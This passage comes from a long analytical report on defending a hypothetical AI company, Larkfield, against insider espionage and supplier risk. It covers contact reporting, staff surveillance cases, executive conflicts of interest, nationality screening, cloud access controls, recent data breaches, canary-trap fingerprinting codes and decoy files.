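A reporting rule lets a company connect approaches that seem harmless separately. Suppose a recruiter contacts five people in a compartment, and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. If each person has only a 10% chance of reporting, it falls to 41%. A patient recruiter who approaches just one person is much more likely to go unreported.

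The reporting rule should be narrow enough for people to follow. Staff should report anyone who presses them for non-public information, offers to pay them for advice about their field, and contact with someone they believe works for a foreign government or intelligence service. They shouldn't have to list every foreign friend. A report should take five minutes to make and get an answer within a day, because people stop reporting if nobody replies. Nobody should get into trouble for reporting late, since the company is better off learning about a consulting job after six months than never.

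Staff in sensitive compartments would tell security about foreign conferences and other work trips beforehand. Larkfield would lend them a laptop containing only what they need and ask on their return whether anyone had taken an unusual interest in their work. A company can also ask to see invitations to speak abroad, particularly when the host is paying. Private travel is harder because employees can reasonably object to explaining a family holiday. Larkfield could offer them a clean phone and a short briefing without asking whom they plan to visit.

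A contact-reporting rule helps even though someone who has already agreed to spy won't follow it. If the company discovers a hidden contact, it can act on the broken rule without proving espionage.

### Surveillance outside the office

Spies can also collect information about staff in cafés and outside their homes. US prosecutors accuse Igor D'iu of working for Russia against a technology and defence company, according to *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026). The indictment doesn't name the company, but the description fits Palantir, whose software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia. D'iu is charged with conspiring to act as a Russian agent, acting as one without notifying the attorney general, interstate stalking and identity-document fraud. He was arrested on 30 October, according to Inquisitr's *Federal grand jury indicts Igor D'iu on Russia agent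 and stalking charges* (2026).

Prosecutors say that handlers recruited D'iu through Telegram and that he photographed laptop screens at café tables near Palantir's offices in Palo Alto. According to Durns, the handlers also told him to leave his laptop near the company so they could connect to it remotely and try to collect information from employees nearby. He allegedly followed one woman's car for nearly 30 miles until she found a police patrol car. FBI agents who searched his flat found a notebook containing ten addresses. Durns says all ten were employees' addresses, but h.ua's *США висунули чотири обвинувачення росіянину Ігорю Д’ю у шпигунстві проти Palantir* (2026) reports that at least five matched employees' homes. They also found files on at least three employees, with family members' names and notes on their strengths and weaknesses.

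These are allegations, and the charges concern surveillance rather than the successful theft of a secret. Notes on someone's family and weaknesses would still help a recruiter or blackmailer. A company can give staff privacy screens for their laptops, ban sensitive work in cafés, and pay a service to remove home addresses from data brokers' websites. It should also run a 24-hour phone line for staff who think someone is following them. After the woman's police report, D'iu allegedly changed his car and phone number. A security team with descriptions from several employees might still have recognised him, whereas a single sighting could easily be a coincidence.

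### Supporting staff under pressure

A recruiter looks for people who need something, such as money, a visa, or relief from a threat. The company can sometimes meet that need first by offering emergency loans, independent legal and immigration advice, and confidential counselling. These cost little compared with an investigation, and they also help many employees whom no spy will ever approach.

Employees need to know, before anyone threatens them, what will happen if they report it. If they expect to lose their job or visa, keeping quiet and doing what the blackmailer asks may seem safer. Larkfield could promise in writing that anyone who promptly reports a threat will keep their salary and won't be dismissed for having been threatened. It might move the person out of the compartment while it and the FBI deal with the threat. A company can do very little for a relative in another country,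 and it shouldn't claim otherwise.

Limited evidence suggests that supporting staff helps prevent spying. Andrew Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reported in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016) that organisations whose staff felt better supported had less insider misconduct. However, the survey was small, and most of the misconduct it measured was not espionage. Healthy organisations may also have both happier staff and better security without one causing the other. Companies have other good reasons to support their staff, so they don't need strong evidence about spying before they begin.

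Colleagues are often the first to notice that someone is in trouble. They will speak up more readily if the person usually gets help as a result, so Larkfield should refer concerns about someone's drinking or debts to a welfare officer. The officer would bring in investigators only if there were signs that the person was passing on secrets.

### When people leave

An employee may have taken files before resigning, as Ding had, and removing their access immediately would then be too late to stop the theft. When someone leaves a sensitive compartment, the company should therefore remove their access and search their file transfers from the previous two years.

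When someone is leaving, Larkfield has to cut off everything they can use: badge, laptop, chat, code, cloud accounts, suppliers' systems and any AI agents still running under their authority. If the person is an administrator, the company must also change any shared passwords they may know. Larkfield should remove access when the person gives notice if they are going to a competitor, and on their last day otherwise. If it treats every leaver as a suspect, people will hide their plans until they have another job, and the company will lose that early warning.

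A departing researcher's memory is a bigger problem. California bans nearly all agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. The company can still enforce confidentiality agreements, so the exit interview should list the specific subjects that remain secret. Larkfield might also offer a senior researcher six months' pay to stay on as an adviser without access to new work, though the researcher can refuse. For someone earning $500,000 a year, that costs $250,000, which is small compared with the value of a method that saves $100 million on each training run. By the end of the six months, a third of the method's 18-month useful life has passed. Former staff should also keep the number for reporting suspicious approaches, because they no longer attend briefings.

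### The Nvidia affair

Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia on 12 November 2026, after allegations of affairs with at least two employees and with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer. The two Huangs are not related. He acknowledged infidelity but had not confirmed a relationship with Alice Huang as of late November, according to *How the Trump administration determined Jensen Huang is not a national security threat* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

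US officials agree that Alice Huang was in contact with people linked to the MSS but disagree on what the contact means, according to AsiaOne's *US officials divided over Chinese spying allegations following Jensen Huang's return* (2026), another Reuters report. A classified memo by Secretary of State Marco Rubio indicated that the MSS had recruited her, according to *The New York Times*. The FBI recently assessed that the intelligence doesn't show her to be an officer or an asset of Chinese intelligence. The CIA thinks the reporting doesn't clearly show that she held or passed on sensitive national security information, but it has left open the possibility of new evidence. It assesses that she was in touch with the MSS because Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate.

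China denies the allegations, and a foreign ministry spokesman called the reporting "unsubstantiated", according to Carbonaro's *Jensen Huang’s defense of China under scrutiny after alleged spy affair* (2026). Jensen Huang told House committee leaders on 1 December that he "did not believe [Alice Huang] was a Chinese intelligence asset or a spy". China's state news agency, Xinhua, also reports in *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026) that he did not believe he had given her any confidential information. This is his own account of what he thought, and he could have been deceived. The public evidence does not establish that Alice Huang was a spy.

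Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November, saying that advice from senior US officials had satisfied it that he posed no national security risk (Tsai, 2026, *NVIDIA Board Reinstates Jensen Huang*). Reuters found that the basis for this advice was weaker than it might seem, because the Justice Department had not formally investigated him. The department drew its conclusion from existing inquiries into whether two Nvidia customers had smuggled chips to China, where it found no evidence that he had knowingly passed on technology. After Huang testified, the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused him of "willful blindness" (CBS News, *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*).

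### Executives need the same rules

A chief executive's relationship with an executive at a large customer is a conflict of interest under ordinary company rules, so Nvidia didn't have to decide whether Alice Huang was a spy to see a problem. If the chief executive had to disclose the relationship, the board could remove him from decisions about that customer and ask for advice on the security risk. The same rule would apply to an engineer dating someone at a supplier, regardless of either partner's nationality.

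General warnings about espionage aren't enough, because people can understand how recruiters work without applying the lesson to someone they trust. According to Reuters, the FBI gave Nvidia's leaders at least two briefings on Chinese espionage tactics. Jensen Huang said he had never received one about Alice Huang, which is compatible with that report. O'Neill warns that by the time security staff raise a concern, an executive "may already be emotionally invested and unwilling to listen".

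Somebody must therefore be able to overrule the chief executive. At Larkfield, the head of security could take a concern directly to a committee of independent directors without telling the chief executive first. The committee could order a briefing, remove the executive from a negotiation or suspend access to a compartment while an outside lawyer examined the facts. The chief executive couldn't dismiss the head of security without the committee's consent. The chief executive would have a right to answer the concern, because a rival inside the company could misuse this power.

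Nvidia has moved in this direction by creating a national security committee made up only of independent directors. Another committee of independent directors was already investigating whether a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Jensen Huang. The board promised that this investigation would be completed, but it reinstated Huang before then. A safer rule would keep an executive out of the most sensitive matters until the inquiry ends, even if they return to the rest of the job.

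Boards will find it hard to suspend the access of a founder who seems irreplaceable. Gonawela (2026), in *The Nvidia Controversy Should Put Corporations on High Alert*, argues that planning for an executive's sudden departure is now a national security matter. If a deputy is ready to take over, directors can suspend the chief executive's access for two weeks without worrying that the company will stop working.

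### Should companies screen by nationality?

Some people argue that a company should be more cautious about citizens of states that can force them to help. Durns points to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires citizens to assist the intelligence services when asked. A government can also threaten relatives who still live there. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over a Chinese government campaign to pressure a former official living in New Jersey into returning to China, where the government wanted to put him on trial. The organisers brought his elderly father to the United States to persuade him. The case shows that China uses families in this way, but not how often it does so to obtain company secrets.

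On this view, an honest and loyal employee may still give in when an intelligence officer visits his mother, and the company can't protect her. That is a real risk, and vetting someone's character does little to reduce it. But the risk depends on where the employee's family lives and what a government wants from the employee. A naturalised American with parents in Moscow may be easier to coerce than a Russian citizen whose whole family lives in California.

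In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids most employers to reject or dismiss people because of their national origin. It makes an exception when the government imposes a national security requirement on a job, but not when a company decides on its own that a nationality is risky. Another law protects US citizens, refugees and many permanent residents from rejection over their citizenship status. Export rules can require a licence before an employer shows controlled technology to some foreign staff, but employers must apply them narrowly. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department allegations that its export checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

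Companies that distrusted researchers educated in China would also lose talent. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of leading AI researchers at US institutions had taken their first degree in China, the largest share from any country, compared with 37% in the United States. Some of the researchers a company turned away would work for the competitors it fears.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) studied how suspicion affects scientists. It surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, near the end of the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage. Of respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had considered leaving the country, though 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology. The paper also found from publication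 records that more scientists of Chinese descent were moving from the United States to China.

Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, and considering a move is a much smaller step than making one. The pandemic and better jobs in China could explain some of the departures. The respondents were academics facing possible prosecution over grants, so the percentages don't apply directly to company staff. The survey is still good evidence that suspicion of a group affects far more people than the few whom investigators accuse.

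Some of the accused were innocent. In 2015 FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, for allegedly sending China the design of a restricted device. Prosecutors dropped the case four months later, after other physicists explained that the drawings showed something else. Investigators who expect people of one origin to be spies are more likely to make such mistakes.

Nationality screening adds little even in an invented example that favours it. Suppose three of Larkfield's 3,000 staff are spies, and two of them belong to a group of 600 foreign citizens whom the company considers at risk of coercion. A member of that group is then eight times as likely to be a spy as any other employee. As before, each of the 60 people who know the training method has a 1 in 100 chance of being a spy, and behaviour analytics flags 90% of spies and 1% of honest people.

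| Whom Larkfield examines | People | Spies among them, on average | People examined per spy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 600 foreign citizens | 600 | 2 | 300 |
| Everyone who knows the training method | 60 | 0.6 | 100 |
| Those of the 60 with unusual behaviour | 1.1 | 0.54 | 2 |

Screening by nationality reaches more spies, but it puts 598 honest people under suspicion and misses the third spy. Screening by access misses spies elsewhere in the company, though they are further from its most valuable secret. Larkfield could combine the two by examining only the foreign citizens among the 60 people in the compartment. If there were 12 of them and the same eightfold difference applied, this would save 960 hours of interviews compared with examining all 60, but miss a third of the spies in the compartment. A foreign service that learned of the policy would recruit American citizens instead.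 Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who spied on the Manhattan Project, were both born in New York.

Larkfield should therefore vet all 60 the same way and ask each whether anyone could threaten them or someone they care about. The threat might come from a foreign government, a violent former partner or a creditor. US clearance investigators similarly weigh each person's particular ties abroad, even for American citizens. Larkfield should use the answers to plan help and safer travel, and have a lawyer check that managers aren't using them to exclude people from a particular country. Some people will hide a threat out of fear, so the company still needs to watch for unusual behaviour by everyone in the compartment, whatever passports they hold.

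## Extending the programme to cloud, software and data suppliers

Besides the 60 people who know Larkfield's training method, some of the company's suppliers can reach it. The files are on a cloud company's servers, the team discusses them on another company's chat service, and everyone logs in through an outside identity service. A data-labelling firm, which pays people to write and grade examples for a model to learn from, may have instructions that reveal part of the method.

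Each of these suppliers employs people who can see some of the material or let somebody else in. They are insiders, like Larkfield's own staff, but Larkfield didn't hire them and may not know their names. Larkfield counted 14 people with access to its best model's weights. If 200 of the cloud company's engineers can also reach those servers without asking permission, the true number is 214. At the earlier rate of one spy per 1,000 people, the chance that at least one of them is a spy rises from 1.4% to 19%.

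Some suppliers are dangerous even though they hold no research. A spy at an identity service could create a login that other systems would accept as genuine. In 2023 hackers broke into the customer-support system of Okta, a large identity company, and took files that customers had uploaded there. Some files contained session tokens, which keep a browser logged in, and the hackers used them to try to enter customers' systems.

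### What a provider can do

The large cloud companies already sell several useful controls, including one that makes support staff ask the customer before they look at its data. In Microsoft's version, Customer Lockbox, an engineer who can't solve a problem with standard tools requests extra permissions, and Microsoft's system checks the engineer's identity and the request's scope. If the work requires customer data, approvers the customer has named receive an email and approve or refuse the request. Unanswered requests expire after four days, and approved access ends after a stated time. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval* describes an equivalent that also lets customers revoke an approval early.

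Both systems have exceptions. Microsoft doesn't ask for the customer's approval in some emergencies, when an engineer sees data by accident while troubleshooting, or when a government makes a legal demand. Google can approve a request automatically during an urgent outage, though not in some of its stricter products. Customer approval therefore controls ordinary support work but won't keep everyone at the provider from seeing the data.

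Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, considers well-managed encryption keys the best protection against a provider's own staff. The customer can keep the keys on a system outside the cloud. Google then sends a reason with every request to use a key, and the customer's system approves or refuses the request under its own rules. Larkfield could accept requests from its own software and refuse those from support engineers. Google Cloud says it can't decrypt stored data without the customer's approval, although the customer still relies on Google to give the true reason. However, according to Google Cloud's *View and act on justifications*, refusing routine system requests makes the service unavailable, and refusing maintenance requests makes it harder for Google to recover from an outage.

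Holding the keys protects stored files, but a running model needs its weights unencrypted in memory. Confidential computing addresses this with processors that encrypt their memory and produce a signed statement of the software they are running. Larkfield's key system would check that statement before releasing the key. An administrator at the cloud company could then restart the machine but not read the weights. The protection is weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys using a device costing under $1,000, placed between the processor and its memory.

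A provider should also give the customer a log of what its staff do. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists the gaps in Google's log. The log omits access that the law forbids Google to disclose, access by Google's standard automated systems, and access that the customer granted to Google staff through the customer's own permission settings. It also omits cases where staff see only the name of a project or storage folder, so Larkfield should use its codewords for those names too.

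The provider also has to monitor its own staff, using behaviour analytics and the other methods it would use against any insider. It can notice patterns that no single customer can, such as an engineer who keeps volunteering for tickets from rival AI laboratories. If a recruiter asks one of its engineers about Larkfield, it should warn Larkfield the same day. The two companies should agree in advance on a phone number for these warnings, because a spy inside the email or chat service could read a written one.

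### One repair from start to finish

Suppose a storage cluster that holds Larkfield's training method starts losing disks, and Larkfield's engineers need the cloud company's help to fix it. Larkfield encrypts its files before storing them, so the cloud company can move and copy the data without being able to read it.

| Step | Who decides | What the support engineer can see | Log entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
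| Larkfield reports the fault | Larkfield's on-call storage engineer | Description of the fault, without project names | Ticket number and time |
| Diagnosis with standard tools | Support engineer | Error counts and disk health | Tools used |
| Request for more access | Cloud company's duty manager | Nothing new | Engineer's name, employer and location; systems requested |
| Customer approval | Larkfield's storage engineer and the compartment owner's deputy | Nothing new until both agree | Both names, the reason and a two-hour limit |
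| Repair | Larkfield's storage engineer approves each command | Encrypted data and coded file names on one cluster | Every command and changed setting |
| Access ends | Automatic | Nothing | Time, and any requests to use a key |

Larkfield needs two approvers because the storage engineer can judge the commands and the deputy knows how sensitive the research is. Both need their permissions before the disks fail, since Microsoft's system ignores approvers appointed after it starts processing a request. If the support engineer sends an unfamiliar script, the storage engineer runs it on a test machine first. If the support engineer asks to read a file, Larkfield treats that as a new request and tries to restore the file from a backup instead.

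On Monday a Larkfield analyst who took no part in the approval compares the ticket, the cloud company's log and Larkfield's own record of key requests. The ticket should explain the purpose of every command. An unapproved key request at 3:15 a.m., or a command that copied data to another cluster, would go to the investigators. The cloud company's security staff review the session separately, because they know what their engineers normally do in such a repair.

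### Microsoft's digital escorts

Supervised access failed in a well-documented case at the US Defense Department. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain the department's cloud systems for nearly a decade. Because the department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents, Microsoft hired Americans with security clearances as "digital escorts". An engineer in China would take on a repair, meet an escort on a video call and send commands, which the escort entered into the government's system.

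Many escorts couldn't tell what the commands did. One contractor advertised the job starting at $18 an hour, mainly requiring a clearance and treating technical skills as a bonus. Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of requests a month from Microsoft's engineers in China. A former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system said escorts wouldn't know if a script with a harmless name was malicious, although he thought it could do only limited damage. Microsoft said that its foreign staff had no direct access, that escorts received specific training and that one of its US employees reviewed requests. ProPublica did not establish that anyone had used the arrangement to spy.

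An escort who understood the commands would have been the most important control. Under US government guidelines, escorts for on-site maintenance were already supposed to be technically qualified. In September 2025 the Pentagon applied the same requirement to its cloud suppliers, ProPublica reported, and told them to log the identities of the escort and engineer, the engineer's country of origin, the commands and any changed settings. It also limited the work to staff from non-adversarial countries, which ruled out engineers based in China. According to ProPublica, Congress wrote this restriction into a law signed that December. The law names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and covers both direct and indirect access.

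A rule about where engineers work is better justified than one about their nationality, because Chinese security services can visit an engineer in Beijing and demand help, and Microsoft could do little to protect that person.

The department also failed to find out who was doing the work. Microsoft says it disclosed the escorts. Its February 2025 security plan, which ProPublica obtained, described escorts for "non-screened personnel" but didn't mention that these people could be foreigners working abroad. John Sherman, the department's former chief information officer, called it a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

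### The Mixpanel and Mercor breaches

The breach at Mixpanel, an analytics firm, involved much less sensitive information. OpenAI relied on Mixpanel to study how developers used its website. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025), hackers got in with a fraudulent text message, and Mixpanel detected them on 8 November 2025. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) says the stolen data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers. The hackers got no passwords, chats or payment details.

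A list of developers could still help a spy choose whom to approach and make a false message more convincing. The best control would have been to send Mixpanel random identifiers instead of names and email addresses, which OpenAI could have done alone. An analyst can count how many people click a button without knowing who they are. A faster warning would also have helped. OpenAI dates Mixpanel's discovery to 9 November and says it received the affected data 16 days later, on 25 November. It then dropped Mixpanel and raised its security requirements for all suppliers.

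Mercor, which recruits experts to produce and grade training data, had customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). In March 2026 hackers published altered versions of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. These stole credentials from any system that installed them, and Mercor was one of many companies affected. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) says the intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data.

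Outsiders can't tell how much the AI companies lost. The Record reported that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, and unconfirmed reports said the data included customers' datasets and details of secret projects. Mercor (2026) says the effect on customer information was "very limited" because many customers use their own platforms for the work. Mercor has an interest in saying so, but the explanation makes sense. If experts write and grade examples on the customer's platform, a thief inside Mercor's systems may find the experts' names and bank details but not the examples.

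Keeping the work on its own platform is therefore the control an AI company could have applied itself. Mercor could have reduced the danger by testing new versions of outside software before installing them and by using credentials that expire within hours. Malicious software that is still running can steal the new credentials too, so Mercor also needed to block unexpected outgoing connections. Mercor says it has since audited its outside software, begun changing its credentials regularly and tightened its network controls.

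Monitoring contractors' computers can also create more material to steal. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) lists screenshot software among the ways Mercor collected data. A screenshot of someone grading answers may show a customer's confidential instructions and the worker's private messages. A supplier that takes screenshots should limit them to the work window and delete them after a few weeks unless an investigator needs them.

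### Contract terms and checks

The time to ask for these controls is before signing, when the supplier still wants the business. Larkfield's contract with any supplier that can reach a sensitive compartment would require the supplier to:

- name every subcontractor and country from which anyone can reach Larkfield's data, and give 30 days' notice of changes
- send Larkfield its access logs as it creates them, so that Larkfield can keep them for two years
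- report a suspected intrusion within 24 hours, even if it doesn't yet know what the intruder took
- tell Larkfield when someone tries to recruit or impersonate staff who work on its account, unless the law forbids it
- preserve records and make staff available if Larkfield investigates.

A supplier can sign all this and fail to do it, and security certificates help only a little. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) describes how a federal scheme approved a large Microsoft cloud product although the scheme's reviewers couldn't vouch for the product's security. Microsoft hired and paid the company that assessed its cloud for the government, as is normal under the scheme. That company, Kratos, strongly denies that customers can buy a favourable result.

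Larkfield should therefore ask its suppliers who could reach its data under any circumstances, from where, and who employs those people. These questions are hard to answer with a certificate. Larkfield should then check which services the controls cover. Google, for example, asks for approval only for the services the customer has enrolled. Larkfield also has to look for permissions it granted a supplier during an old repair and forgot to remove, since no supplier will do that for it.

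### Separating suppliers by compartment

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add formal checks on suppliers at ISL3. At ISL4 and ISL5, they also divide the supply chain into compartments, so that one supplier can't expose everything. Larkfield might give its data-mixing work to one labelling firm and its training schedule to another contractor, and tell neither about the other.

Splitting the method among suppliers helps only if the parts are worth much less separately than together. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year, independently of the others. If one supplier holds the whole method, there is a 5% chance of losing it. If three suppliers hold a third each, the chance that at least one has a breach rises to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, but the chance that all three do is 1 in 8,000. The split therefore works very well if a thief needs all three parts. But if each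 part is worth a third of the method on its own, Larkfield has to manage three contracts instead of one and its expected loss is the same as before.

The breaches may not be independent either. Three suppliers that install the same altered software could lose their data in the same week, as the LiteLLM attack showed. Larkfield should ask which outside services and software its suppliers share before paying to separate them.

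### What these controls cost

The most visible drawback is slower repairs. Google Cloud warns that any time its staff spend waiting for the customer's approval is added to its support times. If Larkfield's $300 million training run lasts 100 days, each hour costs $125,000. If a fault stopped the whole run and the support engineer waited four hours for an approver, the wait would waste $500,000. If nobody noticed the request until it expired four days later, the delay would cost $12 million. Larkfield could instead pay people to be on call all night, perhaps for $250,000 a year. It shouldn't require the same approval for systems that hold nothing sensitive.

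A small supplier, such as a labelling firm with 20 employees, can't staff a security team around the clock or produce detailed logs. If Larkfield insists on both, it may lose a firm with rare expertise and end up buying from the few large suppliers that hold every laboratory's secrets. Larkfield would often do better to give the small firm's staff Larkfield accounts and locked-down Larkfield laptops. It then pays for the security, but it also controls the access and keeps the logs.

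Cloud companies are harder to manage in this way because AI companies need so much computing power. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy it at roughly $800 billion. Some companies that can supply it are also competitors. Google sells computing power to Anthropic, invests in it (Fortune, 2026), and develops the rival Gemini models. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) reports that Anthropic also has a $1.25 billion-a-month cloud agreement with SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Either side can cancel the agreement on 90 days' notice.

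A cloud company is unlikely to steal a customer's weights deliberately, because it would risk its whole cloud business and, if it had invested in the customer, the value of its stake. But one of its employees might want to help a colleague who works on the company's own competing model. The company can also learn a good deal without opening the customer's files, because it knows how many chips the customer uses, when a large training run starts and how long it lasts. The contract should forbid the company to share these usage records with its own AI researchers, and should let an outside auditor check who has read them.

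Using a second cloud company makes it easier to leave the first, but if both hold the full weights, a thief needs to break into only one. If each has the same 5% risk of a breach in a year, the overall risk rises from 5% to nearly 10%. Larkfield could keep its weights with one company and use the other for less sensitive work. It would then need a tested plan for moving the weights within the notice period, and would have to accept relying on a supplier it can't quickly replace for its most valuable file.

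## Traceable copies and decoys that expose a spy

A spy at Larkfield or one of its suppliers may leave nothing unusual in the logs if he opens only the files his job requires. Larkfield can still catch him by planting something that only a spy would pass on or use. It can give each recipient a slightly different copy of a document, a method called a canary trap, or leave decoys such as false files, credentials, accounts and channels.

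### Giving each reader a different copy

Suppose Larkfield wants to send 200 people a memo about its next training run. An editor finds eight places where the wording can vary without changing the meaning, and software gives each reader a different combination.

| Place | Version 0 | Version 1 | Copy 77 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | about a third | roughly a third | 0 |
| 2 | begins in May | starts in May | 1 |
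| 3 | data and code | code and data | 0 |
| 4 | does not | doesn't | 0 |
| 5 | the team expects | we expect | 1 |
| 6 | 20% | 20 per cent | 1 |
| 7 | however | but | 0 |
| 8 | on Friday | this Friday | 1 |

If the memo leaks with the word choices 01001101, it came from copy 77. Elon Musk said in 2022 that Tesla had once identified a leaker with emails that differed only in having one or two spaces between sentences. Retyping the text removes the spacing pattern but keeps the word choices.

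Every version has to read naturally and agree on the facts that people will act on. An engineer may ruin a training run if his memo gives a different software setting. Larkfield also has to send each copy separately and stop people forwarding it, because a manager who forwards her copy gives her whole team the same version. Two investigators outside the research team should keep the list that matches codes to people for as long as the secret matters, and use new codes for the next memo so that nobody can learn the pattern.

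A canary trap works only if the company sees the leaked copy, for example when a journalist quotes it, a competitor has to produce it in court or a government agency finds it. Like other leak investigations, it is therefore much better at finding journalists' sources than foreign spies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place canary traps for training recipes at ISL4, which is aimed at state attackers. Larkfield should shorten the list of people who receive the recipe before making 200 versions.

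### The mathematics of tracing

Each two-way choice doubles the number of possible copies, so k choices distinguish up to 2^k recipients. Seven choices give 128 copies, which is too few for 200 people, and eight give 256.

This works only if the whole text leaks word for word. An extract containing three of the eight places leaves about 200 ÷ 2³ = 25 suspects. A paraphrase, which a language model can produce in seconds, may remove all eight. Small changes can also point to the wrong person, because 200 of the 256 codes belong to somebody. If the leaker changes one place at random and Larkfield assigned the codes at random, the altered copy has a 199 in 255 chance (78%) of matching an innocent colleague's.

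More variations help investigators trace extracts and slightly altered copies. If the memo had 54 places where each reader randomly got one of two wordings, a third of the memo would contain about 18 of them. The chance that any of the 199 innocent readers matched all 18 would be at most 199 ÷ 2^18, less than 1 in 1,000. If the leaker had altered a few words, investigators could look for the closest match. A varied fact, such as the codeword for a project, would survive a paraphrase, but readers who discussed the memo would soon notice that their codewords differed.

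Two recipients who compare their copies can do more damage. Their random eight-place codes differ in about four places, and they can choose either version at each. That gives them 2^4 = 16 possible texts, of which two are their own copies and about 11 match those of innocent people.

Dan Boneh and James Shaw proved in *Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data* (1998) that no code can identify a guilty recipient with certainty if two out of three or more recipients may collude, even if colluders can find and alter a mark only where their copies differ. Their proof uses a text that has, at each place, the version that most of three recipients received. Any two of the three could have made this text, because they have the majority version where their copies agree and can choose it where their copies differ. No single person belongs to all three pairs, so an investigator can't be certain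 that any particular one is guilty.

Boneh and Shaw therefore accepted a small chance of error. Their codes repeat each kind of mark many times in a secret order. A group that doesn't include a given recipient can't tell two particular kinds of mark apart, so it will alter both at about the same rate. If the rates differ clearly, that recipient probably took part. The number of marks grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of colluders, so the codes become long.

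Gábor Tardos's *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (2003) reduced the number of places needed, so that it grows with the square of the number of colluders. For each place, the company secretly picks a probability p, and each reader receives version 1 with that probability. When a leaked copy contains version 1 at that place, every reader who received version 1 gains √((1 − p)/p) points and everyone else loses √(p/(1 − p)). If p is 0.1, a match gains 3 points and a mismatch loses a third of a point, so an innocent reader's average is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0. The colluders score higher as a group because they made the leaked copy from their own copies. Investigators accuse anyone whose total passes a threshold.

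Tardos's original code needs this many places:

m = 100 × c² × ln(1/ε)

Here c is the largest number of colluders the code should withstand, and ε is the chance of accusing any given innocent person. To keep the total risk of a false accusation among 200 readers below 1%, ε must be 0.01 ÷ 200, or 0.00005. The logarithm is then 9.9, which Tardos rounds up to 10. Two colluders require 4,000 places and five require 25,000. Later researchers found much shorter codes, but even a code a tenth as long would need 400 places to withstand two colluders, and a one-page memo has about 500 words. The proofs also assume that colluders leave identical passages alone, so a paraphrase defeats these codes as well.

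### Marks that readers can't see

Images, video and large files can hold long identifying codes. A company can show its most sensitive documents only in a viewer that draws each page as an image, with tiny shifts in spacing or brightness that encode the reader's name. A well-designed mark can survive a screenshot and sometimes a photograph of the screen, but it is lost if someone retypes the text. A visible watermark with the reader's name is easier to crop out but may discourage an employee from taking the picture. Names stored in a file's hidden properties offer the least protection because ordinary software can delete them.

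Many colour printers add faint yellow dots that encode the machine's serial number and the time. In 2017 the news site *The Intercept* published a scan of a secret US report, and outside researchers decoded the dots from the scan. According to the FBI's affidavit, however, an internal audit led to the source. It found that six people had printed the report and that one of them, the contractor Reality Winner, had emailed the news site from her work computer. Hidden marks can confirm a suspicion, but a company that logs its printing and gives few people access may not need them.

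### Decoy files and credentials

A decoy can catch someone before anything leaks. Brian Bowen and colleagues at Columbia University describe what makes a good decoy in *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents* (2009). A decoy is perfectly believable if an attacker shown it beside a real file picks the real one only half the time. It should also be tempting, easy for the attacker to find and unlikely to interfere with honest work. Their decoys contained false logins that raised an alert when someone used them, and hidden beacons that contacted a server when someone opened the file.

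Decoys needn't be perfect. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021) points out that most things on a computer network are real, so attackers tend to assume that decoys are too, even when they see contrary evidence. Larkfield could make a decoy file in the format of its weekly results, with a dull name, a plausible editing history and contents that look right but are useless. A decoy credential could be a key to an empty storage account, and using it would only raise an alarm.

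Decoys belong where a spy is likely to look and honest colleagues have no reason to, such as the archive of a finished project. A decoy key can go in a settings file that no running program reads. Scattering decoys at random doesn't help much, because honest colleagues will open them too. If five of the 100 files in a folder are decoys, a spy and an honest colleague who each open ten at random have the same 42% chance of opening at least one decoy.

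Larkfield should first run its decoys for two weeks without acting on the alerts, and move any that ordinary work touches. Backup software, virus scanners and search tools open every file they can reach, so the alarm has to recognise their accounts. The internal AI assistant mustn't draw on decoys in its answers, or an innocent question about training schedules could lead someone to one. When a real alert arrives, an investigator should be able to see within minutes which account and device were involved, and whether a person or an AI agent acted.

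Some kinds of contact are much stronger evidence than others. Suppose three of Larkfield's 3,000 staff are spies, and assume these invented rates for a year:

| Event | Spies who do it | Honest staff who do it | Share who are spies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening a decoy file | 30%, or 0.9 people | 0.1%, or 3 people | 23% |
| Using a decoy credential | 20%, or 0.6 people | 0.001%, or 0.03 people | 95% |

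People can open a file by clicking the wrong line. To use a credential, they have to copy it and try it somewhere else.

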